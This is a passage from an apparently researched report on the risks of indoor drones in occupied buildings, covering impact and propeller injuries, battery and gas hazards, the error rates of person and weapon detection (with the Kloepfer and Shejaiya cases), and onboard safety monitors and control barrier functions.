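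The example drone's 24.5 J lies between the two limits, but it may pass both, because a drone bends, breaks or glances off when it hits someone and so transfers only part of its energy. FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021), which explains the rule, gives the example of the DJI Phantom 3. In one orientation, this drone would have to hit a head with 130 foot-pounds (176 J) to do as much harm as a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 J).

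That figure comes from ASSURE, a university research group that ran more than 512 impact tests and simulations for the FAA. Small changes in the drone's angle or the point of impact made a large difference. According to AIN's *Minimal consequences noted drone human collision study* (2019), the researchers found the worst hits hard to produce even under controlled conditions.

A cautious rule of thumb is to treat the drone as a rigid object that transfers all its energy. On that assumption, a drone falling from 2.5 m would stay below the stricter limit if it weighed less than about 600 grams, and below the looser one if it weighed less than about 1.4 kilograms.

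ASSURE and many companies told the FAA that its limits were too strict, and the European aviation regulator recommended 80 J. The FAA answered that drones in Europe's 80 J class must also meet requirements for structure, navigation and data links that the American categories do not include. *Standard Test Method for Assessing the Safety of Small Unmanned Aircraft Impacts*, from the American standards body ASTM, suggests that some drones with less than 73 J may not need rigorous testing.

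Others worried that the limits were too loose. New York City asked what they would mean for infants and elderly people. The FAA replied that the 11 foot-pound figure averages the risk over adults and children who are standing, sitting or lying down. This average is a poor guide to the risk for one injured person under a collapsed floor.

The limits also cover only how severe an injury can be, not how often drones crash. Holders of 175 FAA waivers for flight over people reported no injuries between 2016 and September 2020, but drones hit things far more often in damaged buildings than in open air.

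Aviation rules generally do not apply indoors, so these limits are only a reference point there. Category 3's operating conditions would also be hard to meet inside a building. They require either that the people below be on a closed site and know a drone may fly over them, or that the drone not stay above anyone unless that person is taking part in the operation or is protected by a roof or vehicle. Indoors, the building's roof does not protect people from a drone flying under it, and they may not know the drone is coming.

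### Tests on heads and necks

Researchers measure blunt injuries with crash-test dummies, mostly using limits from the car industry. For the skull, they calculate the head injury criterion, or HIC:

$$\text{HIC} = \max\left[(t_2-t_1)\left(\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a\,dt\right)^{2.5}\right]$$

Here *a* is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the start and end of the interval, up to 15 milliseconds long, that gives the highest score. The usual limit is 700. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by more than five.

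In *Experimental Investigation and Safety Classification Evaluation of Small Drone Collision with Humans*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025) dropped three DJI drones onto the head of a seated dummy. They calculated the lowest height from which each drone would reach an injury limit. The last column converts that height into energy.

| Drone mass | First limit reached | Height of fall | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
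| 0.43 kg | Head | 17.5 m | 74 J |
| 0.907 kg | Head | 17.2 m | 153 J |
| 4.53 kg | Neck | 1.6 m | 71 J |

Energy alone is a poor predictor, since the middle drone needed about twice as much as the others. This may be partly because of a gap between its shell and inner structure, which the researchers believe smoothed the force on the neck. They dropped the two lighter drones from no higher than 11 m, so the heights for those two are extrapolations.

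For falls of 1 to 6.6 m, the 0.907-kilogram drone stayed in the second of four safety grades, so its worst reading was between a quarter and half of the limit. A drone of this size that falls from an ordinary ceiling is therefore unlikely to break a healthy adult's skull or neck. A 4.5-kilogram drone, however, reached the neck limit in a fall shorter than the height of most adults. None of the eight drones in the US Army's indoor tests was that heavy, but a drone could reach that weight if its designer kept adding sensors and batteries.

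The dummy also poorly represents many of the people in these buildings, because it has the build of an average man and a neck stiffer than a real one. Bai and colleagues did not measure how fast the head rotated, although rotation causes most brain injuries, including concussion.

In *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Campolettano, Bland and colleagues (2017) measured how a dummy's head rotated when they flew drones into it and dropped others on it from 5.5 m. On average, the falling drones posed a greater risk of injury, although they were moving more slowly. Drones in flight often hit the head with one of their arms or legs and spun away, while falling drones more often landed on it with their heavy base.

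The results depended strongly on the drone's mass. With a 1.2-kilogram drone, the estimated risk of a serious neck injury stayed below 10% in the falls. It reached 11.6% when the drone flew straight into the dummy's face in a test meant to reach its top speed of 16 m/s. With an 11-kilogram drone, the median risk in the falls was 70%. A small drone that bumps into someone at 2 m/s has about 1/64 of the energy it would have at 16 m/s, so at that speed its blades are probably more dangerous than its weight.

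### Cuts and eye injuries

The blades move much faster than the drone. If a propeller has a diameter *D* and turns *n* times a second, the speed of its tips is:

$$v_{\text{tip}} = \pi D n$$

A 5-inch (12.7 cm) propeller turning 11,475 times a minute has a tip speed of 76 m/s, or about 275 km/h. At that speed, a 3-gram propeller with its mass spread evenly along its length has about 3 J of kinetic energy (*mv*²/6, where *m* is its mass and *v* its tip speed). This is more than the whole 1-kilogram drone has in slow flight. After the blade touches skin, the motor keeps driving it until the motor stalls or the software cuts the power.

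In *UAV Drive Units Testing at Pork Tissue* (2018), Absolon, Havlová and Hůlek slowly pressed spinning propellers of different sizes against pork leg and the inner side of pork ribs. The table shows their results for plastic propellers.

| Propeller | Wound in leg | Wound in ribs |
|---|---|---|
| 5-inch | 15 mm long, 0.1 mm deep | None reported |
| 8-inch | 40 mm long, 0.1 mm deep | 60 mm long, 5 mm deep, bone scratched |
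| 13-inch | 30 mm long, 7 mm deep | 70 mm long, 5 mm deep, bone cut |
| 15-inch | 50 mm long, 10 mm deep | 80 mm long, 8 mm deep, bone cut |

The 5-inch result is the closest to a small indoor drone, and the wound was shallow. But pig skin is tougher than human skin, and the blades tore the tissue in several places, which would make the wounds hard to stitch. The results were also published before the medical analysis was complete. The Next Web's *Here's what can happen when a drone propeller hits a slab* (2016) reports that researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark threw spinning propellers into pork to add the speed of a real collision.

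The final draft of the International Organization for Standardization's *Civil small and light unmanned aircraft (UA)* (2023) describes a more uniform test, in which testers drive a drone's turning blades into artificial skin and grade the cut. The draft covers drones of 0.25 to 4 kilograms, which includes most indoor models. According to the draft, cuts from light drones can be more serious than blunt injuries.

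Gorucu and Ampatzidis, in *Drone Injuries and Safety Recommendations*, examined 89 drone injuries treated at a sample of American emergency departments between 2015 and 2019. They estimate that 72% of drone injuries nationwide were cuts, mostly to the fingers, and that hospitals sent 95% of patients home after treatment. The propeller of Shield AI's V-BAT, a much larger outdoor aircraft, has also injured people.

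Children more often suffered injuries to the head and face. Khan and Brown (2021), in *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children*, found 26 cases from 2010 to 2019, 15 of them involving the head or face. In one, a drone cut a 21-month-old's cornea. They also cite reports of a nine-year-old with a ruptured eye and a 13-year-old with a fractured skull.

These figures come from hobby drones, and nobody counted the flights, so they don't give an injury rate for rescue or military use. They do show which injuries to expect. Most are cut fingers, but the rare severe ones include ruptured eyes, which the tests on pork and dummies do not measure.

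### What propeller guards do

The FAA bans drones in Categories 1, 2 and 3 from having exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. It first planned to exempt Category 1, but pilots' associations pointed out that even a drone under 250 grams can cut someone. Aviation rules don't apply indoors, so the buyer has to decide whether to require propeller guards.

*PufferBot* (2020) notes that many propeller guards protect the blades only from the side, while a full cage encloses the whole drone. A ring around each propeller can stop it from catching on a wall or a passing shoulder, but does little to protect someone on the floor who reaches up and touches the blades from below. A cage prevents this if its openings are too small for a finger.

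Neither type of guard prevents a fall, and both add weight. *Tombo Propeller* (2022) warns that cages greatly reduce flight time and that their bulk may make collisions more likely. With the same rotors, the power needed to hover is proportional to mass^1.5. Adding a 150-gram guard to a 1-kilogram drone therefore raises that power by about 23% and cuts a ten-minute flight to about eight minutes. The added weight also raises the energy of a 2.5 m fall from 24.5 to 28.2 J, although a flexible guard may cushion the blow.

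A well-shaped guard can recover some of this loss. *Flexible Morphing Aerial Robot with Inflatable Structure for Perching-based Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that a duct around the propeller produced more thrust than a bare propeller at most power settings. Adding a dome over the top reduced thrust slightly compared with the duct alone. The designers saved weight by printing parts of the guards in a low-density plastic foam.

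*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) points out that a small protruding part can pierce flesh with little energy, and recommends ducts and smooth shells. In Campolettano and colleagues' tests, a piece of broken propeller lodged in a test dummy's skin, so a guard that also stops fragments is better than one that only keeps fingers out.

Pilots of some indoor drones rely on rotor guards in normal flight. Police Magazine's *SWAT Sends in the Drones* (2022) describes the Loki Mk2, which has fully shielded rotors. The head of the company that sells it says pilots often have to bounce it off walls and floors to reach their target. That is reasonable in an empty corridor, but a pilot who is used to doing it may leave too little room around a person.

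Full propeller guards seem worth the shorter flight time when a drone flies near people. A team that needs to fly longer can leave them off if it knows the building is empty, but teams usually search a building because they don't know whether anyone is inside.

### Casualties, occupants and rescuers

A trapped casualty cannot move out from under the drone and may be unable to cover their face. They may be lying down, so the drone has further to fall, and they may already have a neck injury. An operator who has found someone will naturally want to hover above them for a clear view, but that is where the drone is most likely to hit them if a motor fails.

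It is safer for a drone to view a casualty from the side. A drone that loses power 2.5 m up takes about 0.7 seconds to fall, and at 2 m/s it travels 1.4 m forwards in that time, so one that approaches slowly and stops 2 m away would normally land short of the casualty. Flying lower also helps, because a fall from 1 m has 40% of the energy of a fall from 2.5 m.

A frightened occupant may run, hit the drone or try to grab it. If someone running at 3 m/s collides head-on with a 1-kilogram drone flying at 2 m/s, the impact speed is 5 m/s and the collision energy is up to 12.5 J, compared with up to 2 J if the person were standing still. A person who grabs the drone or knocks it down is likely to touch the blades.

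The drone can also hurt people without touching them. In Khan and Brown's records, nine of the 26 children were injured this way, several by falling while chasing or retrieving a drone. Someone fleeing from a drone in a dark, damaged flat could also fall. Guards may help a little, because the developers of the inflatable robot report that guards also make people less uneasy. A loudspeaker could help more if someone outside used it to explain what the drone is and ask the occupant to stay still.

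A rescuer usually knows about the drone and may wear a helmet, gloves and a face mask. ASTM accounts for helmets by letting testers adjust the acceptable level of head injury for first responders who wear them. But a rescuer with breathing equipment may take up half the width of a 1.5 m corridor, leaving little room for a drone that returns that way after losing its link. Even a 2 J bump could make someone on a ladder or a broken staircase lose their footing.

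Rescuers also have to recover drones that have landed or crashed. Police Magazine reports that BRINC's Lemur S can flip itself over after landing on its back and take off again. It can also sit on the floor and keep watch for up to ten hours. A Lemur S that is lying still could therefore take off again, so the operator should disable the motors before anyone picks it up.

### Battery fires, gas, dust and glass

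Drone batteries have caught fire. Khan and Brown describe a three-month-old baby who inhaled smoke after a drone battery exploded in a house. The baby went home after hospital treatment. One of the Czech-led team's drones also burned after a crash. Campolettano and colleagues removed the batteries before their drop tests to reduce the risk of fire.

A battery that supplies 100 watts for ten minutes holds 60,000 J, about 2,400 times the energy of the example drone's fall. A crash can crush the cells and short-circuit them, which releases this energy as heat. The burning materials add more heat. A casualty in a small gap under rubble could not escape the smoke. ISHN's *Here's what might happen if a drone hits a person* reports that ASSURE's researchers wanted a separate safety standard for lithium batteries.

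A drone could plausibly ignite leaking gas. Methane can explode when it makes up about 5% to 15% of the air, and a spark of roughly 0.3 millijoules is enough to ignite it. Most drones have brushless motors, which don't spark in normal use, but a loose connector or damaged battery can. Even a soft landing could break a connection. A team that suspects a leak should measure the gas before sending in an ordinary drone.

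A drone could plausibly hurt someone who cannot turn away, because the downdraught from its rotors could blow soot or plaster dust into their eyes and lungs.

A drone could also dislodge rubble, but this is probably a smaller concern. The downdraught pushes with a force equal to the drone's weight, so a 1-kilogram drone presses on the rubble below about as hard as a litre of water would. That could shift loose tiles or plaster, but it is unlikely to move a concrete slab unless the slab was already about to fall. A drone that hits a hanging piece of ceiling could bring it down more easily than the downdraught could.

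When a drone breaks a window to enter a building, the falling glass could injure people inside. The Lemur S carries a spinning glass breaker on its nose, and Police Magazine notes that the falling glass is likely to bring the drone down as well. The drone has rotor guards and a strong frame to survive this, but a person under the window could be hurt. Glass from an upper window can also fall on the team outside. In a burning building, a broken window also lets in fresh air, which can make the fire grow quickly.

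## When the drone's report is wrong

A drone's false report can do more harm than its propellers. Rescuers may enter an unsafe flat because the drone reported a hot radiator as a survivor, or walk past an occupied flat that it marked as empty. Soldiers or police may shoot an unarmed person because they believe the drone detected a gun.

### From image to decision

A report passes through four steps. A camera records an image. Detection software marks whatever looks like a person or a weapon and gives each detection a confidence score. Mapping software locates each detected object and marks it on a map. Someone outside then reads the map and decides what to do. With a remotely piloted drone, the operator often watches the video and calls out what they see instead of relying on the software.

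Detection software can miss everyone in a dark image. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) digitally darkened aerial photographs to about a twentieth of their original light, equivalent to a dim dusk. Three detectors that had worked in daylight then found nobody. In 300 real drone images taken at night, software found 2 of 759 people. The operator gets no warning, because the software returns the same empty result whether or not someone is in the dark room.

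Detection software reports an object only when its confidence score is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. A lower threshold finds more people but also causes more false alarms. In *SAFARI*, Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026) sent a four-legged robot to search outdoor sites for people and objects, and set the threshold at only 0.12. Their software gave scores below 0.6 even to objects in plain view and good light, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of being right.

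A detection threshold that works in one place may not work in another. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) set thresholds for a common small detector at one mountain location. When they tested it at other locations, it raised 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as the thresholds were meant to allow.

The mapping step adds the drone's own position error. *Active Visual Perception*, a 2026 review, points out that even a correct detection is hard to tie to a place without reliable positioning. If the drone's position estimate is a metre off, a person on one side of a partition can appear on the map in the next room. The person's symbol also stays in the same place on the map after they walk away.

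People can misinterpret what a drone shows them even when the footage is accurate. In December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. According to the Israeli army's inquiry, *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths*, a drone had filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 m away the day before. The building was near blue barrels of a kind the troops had found packed with explosives elsewhere. An army spokesman said the forces assumed the building was booby-trapped and marked it as such for other units.

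That mark conveyed the army's interpretation of the signs but not the possibility that hostages had written them. Israel National News, citing the broadcaster Kan, reports that nobody told the battalion that took over the area about the sign. The Times of Israel gives another reason in its headline, *IDF didn't consider hostages could be walking around warzone*. People who are sure that something cannot happen may not change their minds even when they see a clear picture of it.

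### A person or weapon that is not there

Suppose 1 in 100 people in the buildings a team searches is armed, and the drone's detector flags 95% of armed people and 5% of unarmed people. These figures are illustrative, not measurements from a real drone. If the drone sees 10,000 people, 100 are armed and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 unarmed people. Only 95 of the 590 alerts, about 16%, are correct.

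In general, if *p* is the share of people who are armed, *s* the share of armed people the detector catches and *f* the share of unarmed people it wrongly flags, the chance that an alert is right is:

$$P(\text{armed} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

The same detector gives very different results in different buildings.

| Share of people who are armed | Chance that an alert is right | Chance that a person without an alert is armed |
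|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% |

Most alerts would be false in a block of flats full of families, but most would be right in a house where a gunman has barricaded himself in with one hostage. An operator who has learned to trust the detector in raids on armed groups could so be badly misled in an ordinary home. If 1 person in 100 is armed, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for 90% of alerts to be right.

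Video makes false alarms more likely because the software checks the same person many times. With a 5% chance of error on each of 20 independent checks, an unarmed person has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alert. If the errors were independent, requiring two alerts in a row would raise the chance that the drone's report is right from 16% to 78%.

However, the errors are often not independent. A phone that looks like a pistol in one frame will probably look like one in the next. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) lists gun-like objects as a main cause of false alarms, and hands that cover the gun as a cause of misses. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) adds poor video and the small size of a gun in the frame. A drone looking into a dark bedroom from the doorway may face all of these problems at once. Even a correct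 alert shows only that someone has a gun, not that they mean to use it.

Software can also report people who are not there. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) covers detectors that look for whatever the user names. In forest images with nobody in them, one model reported about 21 people per image. Most of the false reports from several other models were of people's belongings, which could at least show rescuers that someone had been there. Kafkasyali and colleagues' robot reported rubble as a human at a partly collapsed building.

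Heat can cause a thermal camera to give false alarms indoors. *TaFall* (2026) describes a thermal sensor that detects falls in homes. Some of its false alarms came from hot objects and from warmth that had built up on a bathroom floor. Smouldering furniture or a recently occupied mattress might cause similar false alarms on a drone.

When a drone reports a person who isn't there, rescuers usually lose time and sometimes make a dangerous climb. Having the drone look again is often quicker and safer. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) proposes two thresholds for the detection score. Above the higher one, the drone stops and alerts the operator. Between the two, it scans the spot again and sends a weaker alert that expires after a while. If the second scan doesn't raise the score, the drone dismisses the detection. This saves the operator's attention,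 but the drone could also dismiss a real person who is hard to see from every side.

### A room marked clear that is not

"Clear" should mean that the drone looked properly and found nobody, but it often means only that the software reported nobody. Kafkasyali and colleagues separate these cases with a map that marks places with signs of a target, places the robot has observed well enough to count as safe, and places where the evidence is inconclusive. Their software counts an image without a detection as evidence of absence only where it calculates that the object could have been seen.

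That calculation depends on the expected size of the object. On a road strewn with litter, the robot found all eight objects when the researchers set the expected radius to 20 cm, but only four in a run with the radius set to 1.2 m. Both times, the software counted more than 99.9% of the accessible area as covered. By the same logic, software set to look for a whole adult could mark a room as clear when only a hand shows above the rubble.

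The searches at the partly collapsed building also show that a robot can cover an area without finding everything in it. In each of three missions, the robot covered 100% of the accessible area, but it found three, two and one of the four targets, which included human figures and bags. The researchers attribute the misses to low contrast between the targets and their background.

The most relevant measurements for people indoors come from *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk, 2026). The researchers recorded people indoors and outdoors, by day and night, with lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera. They scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how many people the software finds and how many of its detections are correct. Büttner, Führer and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of score for thermal images from real rescue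 drones in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions*. Venkat and Anjali instead measured the share of people found.

| Study | What the software had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Walking people | 68.0 out of 100 |
| Kramer and colleagues | Lying people | 18.4 out of 100 |
| Büttner and colleagues | People in thermal images from rescue drones | 55 out of 100 |
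| Venkat and Anjali | People in thermal images from recordings kept out of training | 54.5% found |
| Venkat and Anjali | A motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, in colour video | 0 to 7.5% of samples |

False detections and slightly misplaced boxes also lowered the score of 18.4 for lying people, so it does not mean that the software missed 82% of them. Standing people scored only 22.6, so posture does not fully explain the low score. But people who need rescue are often lying down, and a detector that does far better with people who are walking will tend to find those who least need rescue.

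Training data matters even more than the choice of detector. When Kramer and colleagues removed lying people from the training set, the score for detecting lying people fell from 18.4 to 0.2 for the detector that performed best overall. Its overall score fell only from 65.4 to 62.4, so a buyer who saw only that score could easily miss the detector's near-total failure to find people lying on the floor.

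Partly buried people are the hardest to assess. Kramer and colleagues included some people under debris in their test, but they reported scores by posture, not by how much of the body was visible. They also left out people with fewer than five lidar points on them, who may include some of the most deeply buried. Their recordings contain no smoke or dust, and the sensors were stationary.

The other two studies used drone images taken outdoors from high above, in which a person may be only ten pixels tall. An indoor drone flies much closer, which should make people easier to detect. But furniture can hide them, and in a hot room a thermal camera may not pick out a warm body.

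People still do better than software at this task. Büttner and colleagues gave ten volunteers about 200 thermal images each, with ten seconds per image. All ten outperformed the best detector, and the five with rescue experience did only slightly better than the five without. The detector needed about three milliseconds per image. At the volunteers' pace, one person could check 60 images during a ten-minute flight, so software has to choose which images that person sees.

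Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that someone is in a flat. The drone sees 90% of the space, and its software finds 55% of the people in view. If it reports nobody, the chance that someone is there is still:

$$\frac{0.3\,(1 - 0.9 \times 0.55)}{1 - 0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.55} \approx 0.18$$

The search has lowered the chance that someone is in this flat from 30% to 18%. That is a good reason to search another flat first, but it is weak grounds for ruling this one out and even weaker grounds for soldiers to fire into it.

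### The Kloepfer shooting

The best-documented case of a shooting after a robot's report comes from a police raid in Cherokee County, North Carolina. Late on 12 December 2022, a neighbour told the emergency services that she had heard Alison Mahler scream, then shots, then silence. Mahler's husband, Jason Harley Kloepfer, said in a deposition that he had fired about 45 rounds at a target, according to the Cherokee Scout, a local newspaper. Nobody answered when deputies knocked. The sheriff's office suspected a hostage situation and called in the SWAT team of the Cherokee Indian Police Department.

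Just before 5 a.m., the team threw a robot into the couple's camper trailer. It could not fly, although reports on the case often call it a drone. The Assembly, a North Carolina news site, describes a two-wheeled machine about half the size of a remote-controlled car, with a bright light and a camera. Cherokee One Feather's *EBCI Attorney General releases statement* (2025) calls it a throwable tactical robot with live video. An officer outside controlled the "Throwbot" with a tablet and watched its black-and-white night video, so it was not autonomous.

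The robot woke Kloepfer, who picked up a pistol and pointed it at the robot. The operator told the officers around him that Kloepfer was pointing a gun at the robot. Kloepfer's own testimony confirms this first report.

The report was soon out of date. After hearing voices telling him to come out, Kloepfer put the pistol aside and lit a cigarette. In a deposition reported by the Cherokee Scout, the operator agreed that he had seen Kloepfer with no gun in either hand for at least five to ten seconds. He told the team that Kloepfer was getting up and lighting a cigarette, but not that his hands held no gun. He explained that he did not know where the gun was. He also lost part of his view as Kloepfer came closer to the low camera.

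Kloepfer picked up the robot with his right hand, opened the door and raised both hands. Four seconds after he came out, three officers fired about 15 shots. Two hit him, one in the arm and one in the chest, and he barely survived. The officers said they mistook the robot in his hand for a gun, according to *Police shooting defendants reply to lawsuit*, a report in the Smoky Mountain News.

How much the officers knew remains disputed. The lawsuit alleged that the whole team knew what the video showed, including that Kloepfer was holding the robot. The three officers denied knowing he had no gun, and only two of them said they were wearing headsets that relayed some of the team's messages. A special prosecutor brought no criminal charges. The Assembly reports that in 2025 the county and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians agreed to pay $5 million each. The tribe said settling was not an admission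 of fault.

The robot was supposed to reduce the danger by letting the officers look inside first, but it woke a sleeping man, who reached for his gun. Officers then mistook the robot for a gun.

### What automatic detection would have changed

A weapon detector would probably not have prevented the first call, because there was a pistol. It might have made things worse. If software had put a red "armed" symbol on every officer's screen and left it there, more officers would have received the outdated warning. The detector could also have mistaken the cigarette or a phone for another weapon because the robot's night video was poor.

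Software could have helped by keeping the report up to date. A message such as "pistol last seen on the bed 15 seconds ago, hands now empty" would have given the team more information than the operator did. To produce it, the software would have to track the gun from frame to frame and report when the gun was no longer visible. "No weapon detected" would not have been enough, because Kloepfer could have put the pistol in his pocket.

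The most useful alert to the team might have been "he is carrying our robot," which would not have needed a weapon detector. A motion sensor can register when someone lifts a robot off the floor and could have triggered that alert, or the operator could have given it without any software. A detector working only from the robot's video could not have recognised what Kloepfer was holding, because the camera could not show the robot itself.

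A flying drone would have been louder than a small wheeled robot and harder to pick up, and Kloepfer might have shot at it. If it had been autonomous and out of radio contact, nobody outside would have seen him put the pistol down.

### Better sight or faster shooting

Supporters of military reconnaissance drones argue that soldiers who can see into a room are less likely to kill the wrong people. A soldier in a doorway may have only a second to decide whether a shape is a threat, while an operator outside can look for a minute, ask for another angle and wait. A gun pointed at a drone also puts no soldier in danger, so nobody has to shoot back. In Shejaiya, the drone recorded the hostages' plea a day before they died. The army chief, Herzi Halevi, later said the deaths could have been prevented, according to L'Orient Today's *Israel troops ignored pleas for help before hostage killings*.

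The opposing argument is that armies will use the extra information to shoot sooner. The Defense Innovation Unit lists both building clearance and "targeting" among the purposes of Shield AI's indoor quadcopter. An unarmed drone's report can therefore lead someone else to shoot.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this can happen outdoors. In Ukraine, software already combines video from many drones, and automatic target recognition is routine. The paper predicts that such software will soon choose targets and decide when to strike without a human operator. It argues that people cannot keep up with the amount of data or the pace of decisions that drone warfare will demand. This is telling because the paper supports the change and recommends that the US military adopt such software faster, though with more testing. Its examples come from battlefield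 strikes, however, not searches of occupied buildings.

Neither side has figures on how indoor drones affect civilian deaths, and the Kloepfer case gives some support to both. The video showed that Kloepfer had put down his gun, information that could have saved him from being shot. But the officers nearby heard about the gun and not that he had put it down. The Cherokee Scout suggests that this helps explain why they fired so quickly. This happened without software, but software could send the same kind of short warning to many more people.

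When a drone sends labels instead of pictures, there is less reason to think it helps soldiers see better and more reason to fear it makes them shoot faster. The label "person, back bedroom" gives soldiers a reason to slow down, and if it is wrong, they usually lose only time. The label "armed person, back bedroom" gives them a reason to shoot, and in a building full of civilians it would usually be wrong. The laws of war require attackers to verify a target, but people who trust an automated system tend to check it less.

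Autonomy makes checking a drone's report harder because a drone behind concrete may have only a slow radio channel. Venkat and Anjali's system sends 16 small pictures with each frame, 154 kilobytes in total. At 1 kilobit a second, sending all 16 would take about 20 minutes, and sending one would take about 77 seconds. A team still outside can usually wait that long, but a team with soldiers already in the stairwell may not want to.

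## Safeguards in flight and tests before use

An operator outside the building often reacts too late to prevent a collision, and concrete may block the command to stop. An autonomous drone therefore needs onboard safeguards that act within a fraction of a second. Before a team sends the drone into an occupied building, someone has to test whether those safeguards work in places the designers have never seen.

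### Runtime monitors

The software that steers an autonomous drone is too complex for anyone to check in every situation, especially if it includes a neural network. A runtime monitor is a much simpler program that watches this software in flight and overrides it when a safety limit is near. It repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as flying forwards at 2 m/s.
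2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the drone, and whether the drone could still stop safely afterwards.
3. If it could, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it could not, a backup controller takes over and, for example, brakes and hovers.

Suppose a drone flying at 2 m/s needs 0.8 m to stop, and its controller commands another half-second at that speed, which would take it 1 m further. Continuing and then stopping would take 1.8 m in total. If the drone has 3 m of clear space ahead, the monitor allows the command. If it has only 1.5 m, the backup brakes at once and the drone stops 0.7 m from the obstacle.

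The backup controller also has to bring the drone to a state where it can remain safe. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), a paper on planning flights over cities, defines a backup set as a group of safe states that the backup controller can maintain indefinitely. Indoors, the drone could hover in a clear part of a room, though only until its battery runs out. Each candidate plan follows the complex controller's path until a chosen switching time, then follows a backup path into the backup set.

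*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this kind of switching from a safety filter, which changes a command only as much as safety requires. It also notes that a monitor needs a backup and a rule for switching to it, because an alarm alone is not enough. This matters most indoors, where the alarm may not reach anyone.

Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, tested a monitor that checks how familiar a drone's surroundings are. It compresses the map around the drone into a short code and calculates how likely that code is, given the places used in training. In unfamiliar surroundings, it switches from a fast learned controller to a slower one that plans the whole path through free space. They simulated 100 flights per controller in each of two caves modelled on scans from the Subterranean Challenge final.

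| Controller | Familiar cave: success | Average time | Unfamiliar cave: success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 88% | 43 s | 76% | 38 s |
| Backup | 93% | 145 s | 86% | 133 s |
| Combined | 92% | 46 s | 84% | 51 s |

The combination was almost as reliable as the backup and took less than half the time, which matters a lot when the battery lasts ten minutes. With 100 flights each, the rise in success from 76% to 84% could be partly chance. The gain was clearer in a simpler simulated space full of pillars, where success rose from 71% to 92%. But the backup failed on 14% of flights in the unfamiliar cave, so switching to it did not make the drone safe.

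### Stopping distance

The most basic limit that a monitor enforces is that the drone must be able to stop within the space its sensors have found to be clear. The distance it needs is:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking starts and *a* the deceleration. The first term is the distance the drone covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Solving for the highest safe speed gives:

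$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

A quadcopter can brake at 5 m/s² by tilting back about 27 degrees. With that braking and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a drone that can see only 1 m ahead must stay below about 2.3 m/s. The table shows how this limit changes with the delay and the detection distance.

| Who or what starts the braking | Delay | Obstacle detected at | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
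| Monitor on the drone | 0.2 s | 1 m | 2.3 m/s |
| Monitor on the drone, thin pole | 0.2 s | 0.4 m | 1.2 m/s |
| Software at a ground station, as in the Bonn system | 0.5 s | 1 m | 1.5 m/s |
| Person watching the video | 3.6 s | 1 m | 0.3 m/s |

A person watching the video would have to fly very slowly to stop the drone in as short a distance as the onboard monitor can. A fault such as Nova 2's one-second pause would delay the monitor and raise the stopping distance at 2 m/s from 0.8 to 2.8 m.

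These speeds leave no safety margin, so the actual speed limit should be lower. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. A drone flying at 2 m/s travels 0.8 m in the 0.6 seconds it takes to stop, and someone running towards it at 3 m/s covers 1.8 m in that time. The drone would have to detect the runner 2.6 m away to stop before they met. A runner who comes round a corner will often be closer than that.

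### Control barrier functions

A monitor that only brakes in emergencies can make a drone stop and start at every doorway. A control barrier function instead slows the drone gradually as it approaches a limit. The designer defines a safety margin *h*, which is positive while the drone is safe and zero at the limit, and the software allows only commands that satisfy:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

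The margin, *h*, may shrink no faster than *α* times its current size. Suppose the drone must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, so *h* is its distance to the wall minus 0.5 m, and *α* is 1 per second. At 2.5 m from the wall, the margin is 2 m and the drone may approach at up to 2 m/s. At 1.5 m, it may approach at up to 1 m/s, and at 0.6 m, at up to 0.1 m/s. Because the permitted speed falls with the margin, the drone can approach the limit but never cross it.

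A safety filter uses this condition to correct the planned command *u*ₚ. It picks the command *u* that is closest to the plan and still satisfies the condition:

$$\min_u \|u - u_p\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

If the planner commands 1.5 m/s towards a wall and 1 m/s along it when the margin is 0.4 m, the filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.4 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The drone therefore keeps moving along the wall instead of stopping.

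A drone cannot change its speed instantly, which complicates the mathematics. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) explains that when the margin depends on position but the command is an acceleration, the designer must differentiate the margin twice before the command appears in the condition. The drone's maximum braking also limits *α*. With an *α* of 5 per second, the simple rule would allow 2 m/s at a margin of 0.4 m, but obeying it would then require braking at 10 m/s², twice the example drone's limit.

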